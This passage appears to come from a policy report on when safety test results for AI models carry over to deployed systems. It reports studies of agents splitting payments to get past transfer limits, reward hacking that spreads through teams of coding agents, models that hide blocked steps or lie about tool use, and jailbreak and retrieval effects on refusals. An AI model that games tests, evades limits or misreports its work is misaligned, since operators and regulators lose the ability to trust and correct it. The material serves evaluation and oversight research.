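| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

The highest figure for plain requests, 72% for GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, counts a request as successful if at least one of three tries produced harmful help. The average rate of harmful help in single answers rose from 1.3% to 50%. If every request had the same 50% chance on each try, 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of them would have succeeded at least once in three tries. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some requests succeeded nearly every time and others almost never. As with repeated attempts in capability tests, the three-try figure suits a safeguard claim better, while the single-answer rate is closer to a measure of tendency.

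The same weights complied with 2% of plain requests both bare and in STELLA, and STELLA raised their score on a set of hard science questions from 62% to 76%. DrugAgent lowered that score to 28%. A scaffold can therefore improve a model's science without weakening its refusals, but it can also make both worse.

GPT-5.5 is the most worrying case for a certificate. Under adaptive testing, the bare model gave harmful help on 1 of 50 requests, while the five agents complied with between 19 and 30 of the same requests. Explicit refusals fell from 80% for the bare model to between 6% and 20% for the agents. A state might reasonably have accepted the bare model's result as evidence of strong protections, but that conclusion would have been wrong for all five agents.

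GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four, hardly changed on plain requests in any scaffold. Adaptive testing still raised its rate from 2% to between 24% and 30% in four of them. In DrugAgent the rate reached 8%, or four requests instead of one, which could be chance. It is also not entirely clear why the plain-request results were so good. A keyword search found explicit refusals in only 46% of the bare model's answers (compared with 99% for GPT-5.2) and in 9% of its answers in DrugAgent. The judges found most of the remaining answers to be neither refusals nor harmful. Those answers may have been safe and helpful, or vague or wrong. If they were wrong, a successor that is better at chemistry could cause real harm by responding the same way.

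Lee and colleagues could not identify which part of a scaffold weakens safe behaviour. They switched off Biomni's tools and, separately, STELLA's external tools and its memory. With GPT-5.5, none of these changes moved the adaptive result by more than 4 points, whereas the scaffolds had raised it by more than 50 points over the bare model. Tools alone are therefore an unlikely explanation. The scaffolds' instructions, the added context and the repeated calls to the model could still be responsible.

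The study is small and covers one company's models in one field. All three judges were copies of GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers would work. The adaptive tests ran only once. These limits make the exact percentages unreliable, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a rise from 1 request in 50 to 30 in 50.

### Refusing in words and refusing in payments

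The event that matters for the refund agent is a payment. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, studied payments in a simulated bank. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger transfers to get round the limit. Users asked for transfers that would break these rules. Some asked plainly, while others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, added arithmetic, claimed special authority or said there was an emergency.

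Two models each handled 50 requests of each of the five kinds under three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs. In the first condition, the model could only reply in text. In the second, it had a payment tool, and the software let forbidden payments through. In the third, it had the same tool, but the software blocked forbidden payments. The table gives the share of runs with a payment tool in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

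| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| With added arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| With a claim of authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

When the models could only write text, Llama complied perfectly but Mistral did not, although the paper's abstract states that both did. The results section reports that Mistral's text replies broke the policy in 2% of responses to claims of authority and in 18% of responses to both the arithmetic and the emergency requests. With a payment tool, its rate on emergency requests was also 18%, so there was no gap between text and tool use. On the arithmetic requests the gap was 39 points, not the 57 it would have been if Mistral had complied perfectly in text.

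The comparison has a deeper weakness, because its two violation rates count different events. A violation is bad advice when the model only writes text, but a forbidden payment when it has a tool. The comparison would be closer if the bare model wrote out the exact payment order it would send, with no software to carry it out.

Even so, Llama's results show that a correct refusal in text is poor evidence of what the same weights will do with a tool. In one example, a user asked for $2,000. The model without tools replied that this exceeded the limit, but with a tool it sent two payments of $1,000. An agent could get around the shop's 20-dollar limit on automatic refunds in the same way, by paying a 50-dollar refund in three parts, so the scaffold also needs to limit the total for each order or customer.

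Yu and colleagues argue that testers should count attempted violations as well as completed ones, because blocking can hide how often a model tries. The advice is sound, but the figures they give for it are doubtful. Llama attempted a violation in 82% of the arithmetic runs and completed one in 41%, which they take to mean that enforcement stopped about half. But the software blocked payments in only half of those 100 runs. If the model misbehaved equally often in both halves, the completion rate over all 100 runs would be exactly 41% because half the runs had no blocking.

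Mistral 7B came out in 2023 and Llama 3.1 in 2024. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on tool use, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

Bisconti and colleagues tested more recent models in an office simulation where requests gradually shift from harmless to risky. They avoid the mismatch between words and actions by letting the model edit files in every configuration and scoring those files. Claude Haiku 4.5 left a file in an unsafe state after 20.5% of the risky requests in their simple scaffold and 24.4% in Claude Code, so its behaviour carried over fairly well between the two.

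GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 23.1% in the simple scaffold to 3.8% in the Codex agent. Part of this large apparent safety gain may be inaction, because the system also did less of the harmless work.

### The same safeguard on different models

There is evidence against certifying a good scaffold once and letting operators combine it with any approved weights, which a state might do to save work. Part of it comes from *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on the same medical, legal and technical questions under four scaffolds. Each scaffold was only a set of instructions. One told the model to help users check its answer, for instance by stating its assumptions and suggesting where to verify them.

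Two trained coders, who did not know which scaffold had produced which transcript, rated this help from 0 to 2. With the checking scaffold, all 12 of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts were rated 2, up from an average of 0.42. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with and without it. Llama 4 Scout averaged 1.25 with no scaffold and 0.50 with the checking scaffold, though its differences were not statistically significant.

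Each of these averages rests on only 12 transcripts, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The test also measured help with checking answers, which matters in a hospital or a law firm but is different from refusing harmful requests. It doesn't establish how often safeguards fail to transfer between models, but it does show that one safeguard worked perfectly on one model and did nothing for another. A certificate for a scaffold should therefore name the weights the scaffold was tested with.

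Tests of whole agents give similar results. *HarnessRisk* (2026) covered 14 combinations of model and scaffold and found that changing the scaffold could raise the success rate of attacks on the same model more than fourfold. The safest model also varied by scaffold, with GLM-5.2 doing best in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 doing best in OpenClaw and Hermes. Most of the systems completed their ordinary tasks, so the unsafe ones were not simply broken. A government that picked the safest weights from one ranking and then let its agencies choose their own scaffolds could end up with a less safe system.

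### Agents that see each other's work

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that share files and messages. Each agent's output becomes part of the others' input, so an agent's configuration includes the rest of its team and changes while the system runs.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads in such teams. The agents had to write programs, and each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it, so any agent that made the test pass had cheated.

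Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6-Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, and the software labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

A short calculation shows what this could do to a certificate. Suppose a regulator allows a cheating rate of 10%, tests agents one at a time, finds 7% and approves them. An operator then runs n of them as a team with a shared record. The chance that at least one cheats in the first round is

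q = 1 − (1 − 0.07)ⁿ,

and the expected cheating rate in the second round is 0.94q + 0.04(1 − q). For a team of four this is about 27%, and for a team of 16 about 66%. The calculation assumes that agents cheat independently at first, that the software accepts every cheat and that everybody reads the whole record. Real teams will differ, but every one of those agents would hold a valid certificate.

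Catching the cheats did not always stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. One possible reason is that the record still showed them a method that worked. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the software had accepted a cheat. In that case, 20% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the warning came after.

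Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the unlabelled programs of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The cheating did not always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Starting a fresh agent for each task may therefore be a useful safeguard, and a certificate could specify it.

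Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Its safe behaviour carried over well from one agent to a group, at least for this kind of rule, so the spread of cheating isn't inevitable. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the test.

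The evidence is also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest program could pass. If the shop's refund agents shared a log of approved refunds, a wrongly approved one could set an example in the same way, but Vaid did not test that. Small details of wording also mattered. Telling an agent with an empty record that the software accepts any program that passes the tests raised cheating from about 6% to 44%.

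Group effects are a strong reason to limit what a certificate for one agent covers. The certificate should state whether the agent worked alone in the tests. If the operator plans to run several agents together, the issuer should test the team with the shared record it will use, including some bad entries.

### When a bare-model result can stand in for the system

The results conflict less than they seem to. Safe behaviour carried over well when the scaffold passed the complete request to the model, asked for the same kind of output and faced no determined opponent. These conditions held for the ReAct loop and the critic in Gringras's study, and for plain chemistry requests to GPT-6-Luna. Even so, individual models' scores in Gringras's study changed by up to 2.8 points in the loop and 3.9 with the critic, which would be too much for a certificate with a 1% limit.

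Safe behaviour carried over poorly when the scaffold split up the request, when a tester kept adapting, when the model could act as well as write, and when it could see other agents breaking a rule. But some scaffolds made a model safer than it was on its own, so a bad result from testing the model alone does not prove that a system is unsafe.

Testers can check some of this before they run any safety tests by reading what the scaffold sends to the model. Gringras found the missing options by searching the logs of 1,285 calls. If every logged call from a refund agent contains the customer's full message and the refund rules, the bare model's test result is a reasonable first guess for ordinary customers, but it is a poor one if some calls leave out the rules.

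There is some evidence that safe behaviour carries over better in newer models. In the chemistry tests, scaffolds raised compliance with plain requests by up to 70 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna, and did not raise it for GPT-6-Luna. But these models differ in more than age, and adaptive testing still found a gap of up to 28 points for the newest.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that the choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. In Gringras's results too, Opus 4.6 had the highest direct score of the five models with complete data, and its score fell the most under map-reduce. This is partly arithmetic, since a model with a high score has further to fall, and one that misbehaves everywhere will look consistent. Skill at ordinary tasks does not guarantee safety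 either. In V3AST-Bench, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both completed 97.2% of the harmless tasks in Codex, but their attack success rates differed by 39 points.

At most, the evidence shows that developers have made refusals of openly harmful requests more robust in some recent models. It does not justify looser requirements for new models in general, and a relying state should not accept a model's release date as a reason to skip testing the system.

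A state could still accept bare results for a particular pair of weights and scaffold if somebody had shown that the two match. This takes more work than showing that they differ. The issuer would choose a margin δ, such as 2 points, and run the same n requests through both configurations. If the true difference is zero and a share f of the requests switch between safe and unsafe, the number needed is roughly

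n = f × (1.645 + 1.28)² / δ².

The constants set a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a match and an 80% chance of confirming a real one. In Gringras's data f was 14.8%, so a margin of 2 points would need about 3,200 requests. Testing a refund agent where only 1% of outcomes switch, with a margin of half a point, would need about 3,400.

Fifty requests were enough for Lee and colleagues to detect the jump from 2% to 72%. But they were too few to rule out a rise of nearly 10 points for GPT-6-Luna, which scored 4% both with and without a scaffold. Anyone who wants to rely on the result without a scaffold should first ask to see a larger trial, and ask again when the operator changes the scaffold.

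## Checking the effect of system prompts and retrieved documents

Scaffolds change a model's behaviour partly by adding text to its input. An operator can also add text without a scaffold, by writing a system prompt or connecting a retrieval corpus, and can change these faster than any other part of a deployed system.

The software joins the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the user's message into one string, usually in that order. The scores for the next token are therefore a function of all three texts,

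z = f_W(s, d, u),

where s is the system prompt, d the documents and u the user's message. Changing s changes z even though W is the same.

In the earlier example, a refusal had a score of 4 and a harmful answer had a score of 0, and the harmful answer came up about 1.8% of the time. If the shop adds a line telling its assistant never to disappoint a customer, and this lowers the refusal's score to 1, the harmful answer comes up about 27% of the time with the same weights and temperature.

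Fine-tuning requires a training run and produces a weights file with a new hash, whereas an operator can change the system prompt by editing a text file or releasing software that assembles the prompt differently. The change takes effect with the next request and can be undone just as quickly. An inspector who later examines the weights will find no sign of it, because the weights are identical. The only evidence is in the operator's logs and version history, if the operator keeps them.

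### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on his social network, X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that it updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which unexpectedly restored old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, from 8 a.m. to midnight in Berlin, before xAI disabled the chatbot.

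The old instructions look fairly ordinary. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of them. They told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A reply that matched the tone of an extremist post was therefore extremist too. xAI said the instructions had led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to make its replies engaging. It also said, in a statement that Wccftech reproduced, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

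Suppose one state had certified Grok's weights and another had relied on the certificate. The certificate would have stayed valid for all 16 hours, and a hash check would have found a match, because according to xAI the weights never changed. Anything the certificate recorded about capabilities would still have been true. But testers would have measured any tendencies it recorded under different instructions, so those measurements would no longer have described the bot on X.

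A certificate for the system would have lapsed at 11 p.m., provided its scope included the instructions. If it listed only the hash of a prompt file, that hash might have matched too, because the old lines arrived through code. The issuer should therefore specify the complete text that reaches the model before the user's message, and the operator should log a hash of that text with each request. A program could then spot a mismatch in seconds. Without such a check, the certificate would have lapsed without anyone knowing. A quick alert would have let the relying state know that it no longer had test results for the running system, though it would not have predicted the posts.

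xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model is plausible, though only the company could check it against the logs. It is less convincing as an account of the whole fault. The same lines might have produced nothing worse than rude jokes from another model. On 9 July Musk had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", as Engadget reported, and compliance depends at least partly on training. A regulator could separate the two by running the July instructions on several other models. If only Grok's weights produced extremist posts, every product built on those weights would need a closer look.

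In February 2025, users had already noticed a similar change to Grok's system prompt, a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin, an xAI executive, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025). Users could spot the line because xAI let them read the prompts, and xAI also published the new system prompt after the July incident. Reading a published prompt is an easy check, but it works only if the model actually receives the published text.

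### An instruction that reduces a fault

Added text can also make a system safer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover the same fault under the heading "Blocker Deception".

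An agent that leaves a failed step out of its report can mislead anyone who relies on that report. For example, if a shop's refund agent cannot open the order database and does not mention this, the customer and the accounts team may both believe that the agent checked the order.

The remedy is in C, so it is not included with the weights. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra, with its own prompt, does not automatically get the Codex instructions. Results from Codex would make that company's agent look better than it is, and results from tests without the instructions would make Codex look worse than it is. An operator can also lose the remedy in a careless update, which is how Grok acquired its old lines. The trial by Vishwarupe and colleagues showed that an instruction that works on one model may do nothing for another.

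A word like "substantially" is too vague for a certificate. The relying state would need the exact text of the instructions, the rate of omissions with and without them, and the number of runs.

### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using documents retrieved from a corpus, is popular partly because answers based on trusted documents contain fewer inventions. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, found that RAG made most of the models tested less safe, even when nobody had planted anything in the corpus.

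They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia that a keyword search picked for each question. An AI judge decided whether each answer was unsafe. Two AI judges also examined the paragraphs, and the researchers counted a set of five as harmful if both judges flagged at least one paragraph in it. By that measure, 94.7% of the sets were harmless.

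| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With harmless documents | With harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
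| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The overall rate for Llama-3-8B with documents is the average of its last two figures, weighted by how common each kind of set was:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%.

That is about 30 times its rate without documents. The same calculation gives about 13% for GPT-4o and 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Harmful documents raised the rate more than harmless ones did, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after harmless documents. A regulator who removed every harmful document from the corpus would have prevented fewer than a fifth of the unsafe answers.

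An and colleagues read a sample of these answers. In some, the model turned harmless information to a harmful purpose, such as using a passage about police putting GPS trackers on cars to give advice on escaping a pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from its training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful direct questions but covers summarising sources much less, so a harmful request that comes with documents no longer resembles the ones it learned to refuse. One document was enough to change the model's behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse.

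Two of the exceptions are less reassuring than they look. Zephyr barely changed because it was already very unsafe. Gemma-7B looked safe with documents partly because it was bad at using them. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the text it was given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better example of a model that stays safe with documents. It answered 78% of those harmless questions correctly, and when the documents were harmless it gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of harmful questions.

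The study has weaknesses. The prompt with documents also contained a different instruction, which may explain some of the effect. A paragraph counted as harmful only if both judges agreed, so some harmful paragraphs probably counted as harmless. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separated the causes more carefully by testing five openly released models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. An answer counted as unsafe if two of three AI judges flagged it.

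All five models were least safe when the answer was in the documents, even though every document came from Wikipedia. The share of harmful questions that Qwen-2.5-7B answered correctly rose from 15.9% to 82.9%, and Phi-4-14B's rose from 10.4% to 41.0%. Random articles made every model safer than with no documents, so length alone does not explain the problem. But some of that safety may only mean that the model failed to find the answer in the articles.

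Qwen produced more unsafe answers with on-topic documents than with no documents, Phi slightly more, and the other three about the same number or fewer. The finding that harmless documents can weaken a model's refusals therefore holds for only some models. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe when given either on-topic documents or the answer itself, so a state that ranked these models by their scores without documents could have chosen badly. Neither study covers the strongest current models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the companies' terms of service, but a government laboratory could probably negotiate permission to ask them.

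Attacks found on the bare model also carry over poorly to a system with retrieved documents. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer questions it normally refused. The strings worked well without documents but mostly failed with them. Searching with the documents attached produced better attacks, so these failures don't mean the system with documents is safer. A laboratory therefore cannot support a safeguard claim about a RAG system by replaying attacks found on the bare model.

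### Replaying recorded conversations

Testing a system on a list of harmful questions does not show how often it fails in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a way to estimate that rate before release. The researchers take real user conversations with an older model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts the bad replies. After release, the same grader counts bad replies in real traffic, and the researchers compare the two rates.

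The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalised these forecasts after the release but before looking at the actual rates.

| Behaviour | Forecast from replay | Observed in use | Previous model, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
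| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Replay's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. When the rate of lying about tools tripled, replay correctly forecast the increase. Across three releases, for prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. However, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. An issuer could use replay to warn of large changes but should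 not certify a rate of 1.7 based on it.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, and relatively few came from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the product's environment would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. When replaying conversations for a certificate, the laboratory therefore needs the operator's prompt, tools and settings as well as the model weights.

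Rates also changed while a single model was in service, often by more than between one model and the next. System prompts were updated during the same period, and the researchers could not separate the effect of those updates from that of other adjustments. Whatever the cause, a rate certified under a model's name may be out of date within weeks.

Another advantage of replay is that models find it hard to recognise as a test. An AI detector classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests. Replay's main weakness is that it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

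OpenAI has since used the method on agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast from simulated Codex work. OpenAI reports that across more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because agents act on files and websites, another model has to simulate realistic tool responses.

Operators can also use replay to test a new prompt, by keeping the weights fixed and running last week's conversations with both the old and the new prompt. If the July instructions had made Grok post something extremist in even 1% of replies, replaying 300 posts would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one such reply. But xAI did not intend to change the instructions, so nobody would have thought to test them. The replay would have to run automatically before every software release, including releases that nobody expects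 to affect the prompt.

### Running a replay without the private records

Another state could run a weaker version of this check using public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat instead of OpenAI's private records. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The study replayed about 100,000 of these on five OpenAI models and compared the results with the real-world rates of misalignment.

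The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. When Williams and colleagues compared the two sources directly, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave worse about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates are accurate enough to detect a tenfold increase in a behaviour, but not to confirm that its rate stays under 1%.

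The public data are close to useless for agents. The errors were about 37 times larger on the six faults most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, than on the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

A foreign laboratory has further disadvantages. Sheahan and Carroll ran their main test through OpenAI's full set of safeguards, which an outsider may not be able to reproduce. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so its accuracy for a Chinese developer's models is unknown until that developer compares it with the developer's own records.

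The relying state may have better conversations to test with at home. If the shop operates there, the state has jurisdiction over its past conversations, and the regulator could replay them where privacy law allows. For a foreign product without local records, the state could ask the developer to deposit its forecasts with a third party before release and publish the observed rates afterwards. OpenAI publicly registered its own forecasts in this way. Only totals would cross the border, but the developer would still be counting its own failures, so an inspector should be able to regrade a random sample at the developer's premises.

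### One prompt, a class of prompts, or the worst prompt

An issuer can cover the system prompt in three ways, which differ mainly in how much the operator may change without a new test.

The simplest option is to certify one exact prompt. The claim is then r(W, s₀) ≤ ρ for a single text s₀. The date and the customer's name will vary, so the certificate should fix a template and list the blanks. Even correcting a spelling mistake in the template would void the certificate. An operator that edits its prompt every week would need 52 tests a year, or 156,000 conversations at 3,000 a test, and would be tempted not to report the smaller edits.

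Certifying a class of prompts allows some edits, but a program must be able to check whether a prompt belongs to the class. A class defined as "any prompt that only adjusts tone" would probably have admitted some of the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The class is better defined by its form, for instance a fixed text with five blanks and four approved phrases for each, which allows 4⁵ = 1,024 prompts. Testing each prompt in 300 conversations would take about 307,000 conversations, which is affordable if an AI grader reads them. If a prompt has no failures, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, although among so many prompts a few bad ones could pass by luck.

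A worst-case certificate requires the limit to hold for every prompt anyone might write. Hardly any system could earn one for ordinary behaviour, since a prompt such as "approve every refund" will make most refund agents exceed their limits. A worst-case certificate therefore makes sense only for grave harms, such as help with a chemical weapon, where the developer claims the system will refuse no matter what the operator writes. Testers then have to search for a prompt that gets past the refusal, as they would for any safeguard claim.

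An issuer has the same choices for retrieved documents. It can certify a frozen copy of the corpus, a rule about who may add to it, or the system's behaviour when it retrieves the worst plausible document. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, in which the documents contained the answer, are a mild form of the third option.

A certificate can also combine these approaches according to who controls each piece of text. For the refund agent, the issuer might fix the payment rules word for word and let the shop choose its greeting and opening hours from an approved class. If suppliers can upload their own product manuals, the shop does not control their contents, so the issuer should test the agent with a manual that contains an instruction to pay out.

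## Deciding when a fine-tuned model needs a new certificate

If the shop fine-tunes its model on 3,000 old customer conversations, the hash changes, and a certificate tied to the old hash no longer covers the product, even if the model would answer every question as before. A certificate for a model family, such as "GLM-5.2 and versions derived from it", would still apply, even if the training had weakened the model's refusals.

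A file's hash does not reliably show whether a model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists changes that cannot alter behaviour, such as storing the same weights in another file format. That conversion changes the hash. By contrast, an adapter keeps its changes in a separate file, so the original file still matches its hash although the system's answers have changed. A certificate tied to hashes should therefore list every file of trained weights that the system loads.

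The EU takes the family approach to a developer's own updates. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all of a developer's work on a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life, whether or not the model is on sale. This suits duties that continue for as long as people use the model, such as assessing its risks, but it suits a certificate less well because a certificate reports tests of one file. Files that share a name can differ as much as the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview did.

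### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this could happen even when the training data contained nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) credits that work and reports the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on maths problems, the tone of sentences and code. Filters for toxic text do not help much. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that they can catch openly harmful training examples but not harmless ones, and that 100 harmless examples can be enough to severely damage a model's safety.

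*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested two versions of Llama 3 that at first withstood every attack. After they were trained on 100 harmless examples, 85.7% of the attacks succeeded against one and 59.6% against the other. A second harmless dataset and the Qwen2.5 models showed the same trend. Two useful skills the models had learned, one of them answering science questions, declined much less than their resistance to attack.

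In the earlier example with two possible answers, if training lowered the refusal's score from 4 to −1, the model would give the harmful answer 73% of the time instead of 1.8%, and everything else it knows could stay the same. A laboratory that repeated only its capability tests would conclude that little had changed. But both model families date from 2024, so newer models may lose less.

### Narrow training that spreads

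In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. Its answers to questions unrelated to programming then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

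Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly released models, with 5,400 coding examples. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from any damage that fine-tuning does in general. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun.

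The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, which used different random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices made during training). Three others, including Llama 3.1 70B, showed it in only one run, and the rest did not show it. This is a problem for any state that wants to approve a fine-tuning recipe (the starting weights, the data and the number of steps) instead of a file, because the same recipe can produce one file that meets the certificate and another that breaches it.

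Both of the consistently affected open models have more than 200 billion weights, so the models that matter most to a regulator may be the most susceptible. Misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, an operator could have stopped early with at least 90% of the coding skill and no measurable misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still behaving normally at step 8 of 40 in both runs. To stop at the right point, an operator has to save and test versions of the model during training.

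Other researchers doubt that the effect is stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but it depended heavily on small features of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but differences in answer length explained most of the improvement. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

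A state could not yet rely on inspecting a model's weights for the problem without also questioning the model. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported that an internal "misaligned persona" feature controls the effect, but *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs.

### How far somebody could push published weights

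When a developer publishes a model's weights, someone who intends harm may fine-tune them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous such a person could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated a skilled adversary with a computing budget of more than a million dollars and trained the larger version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

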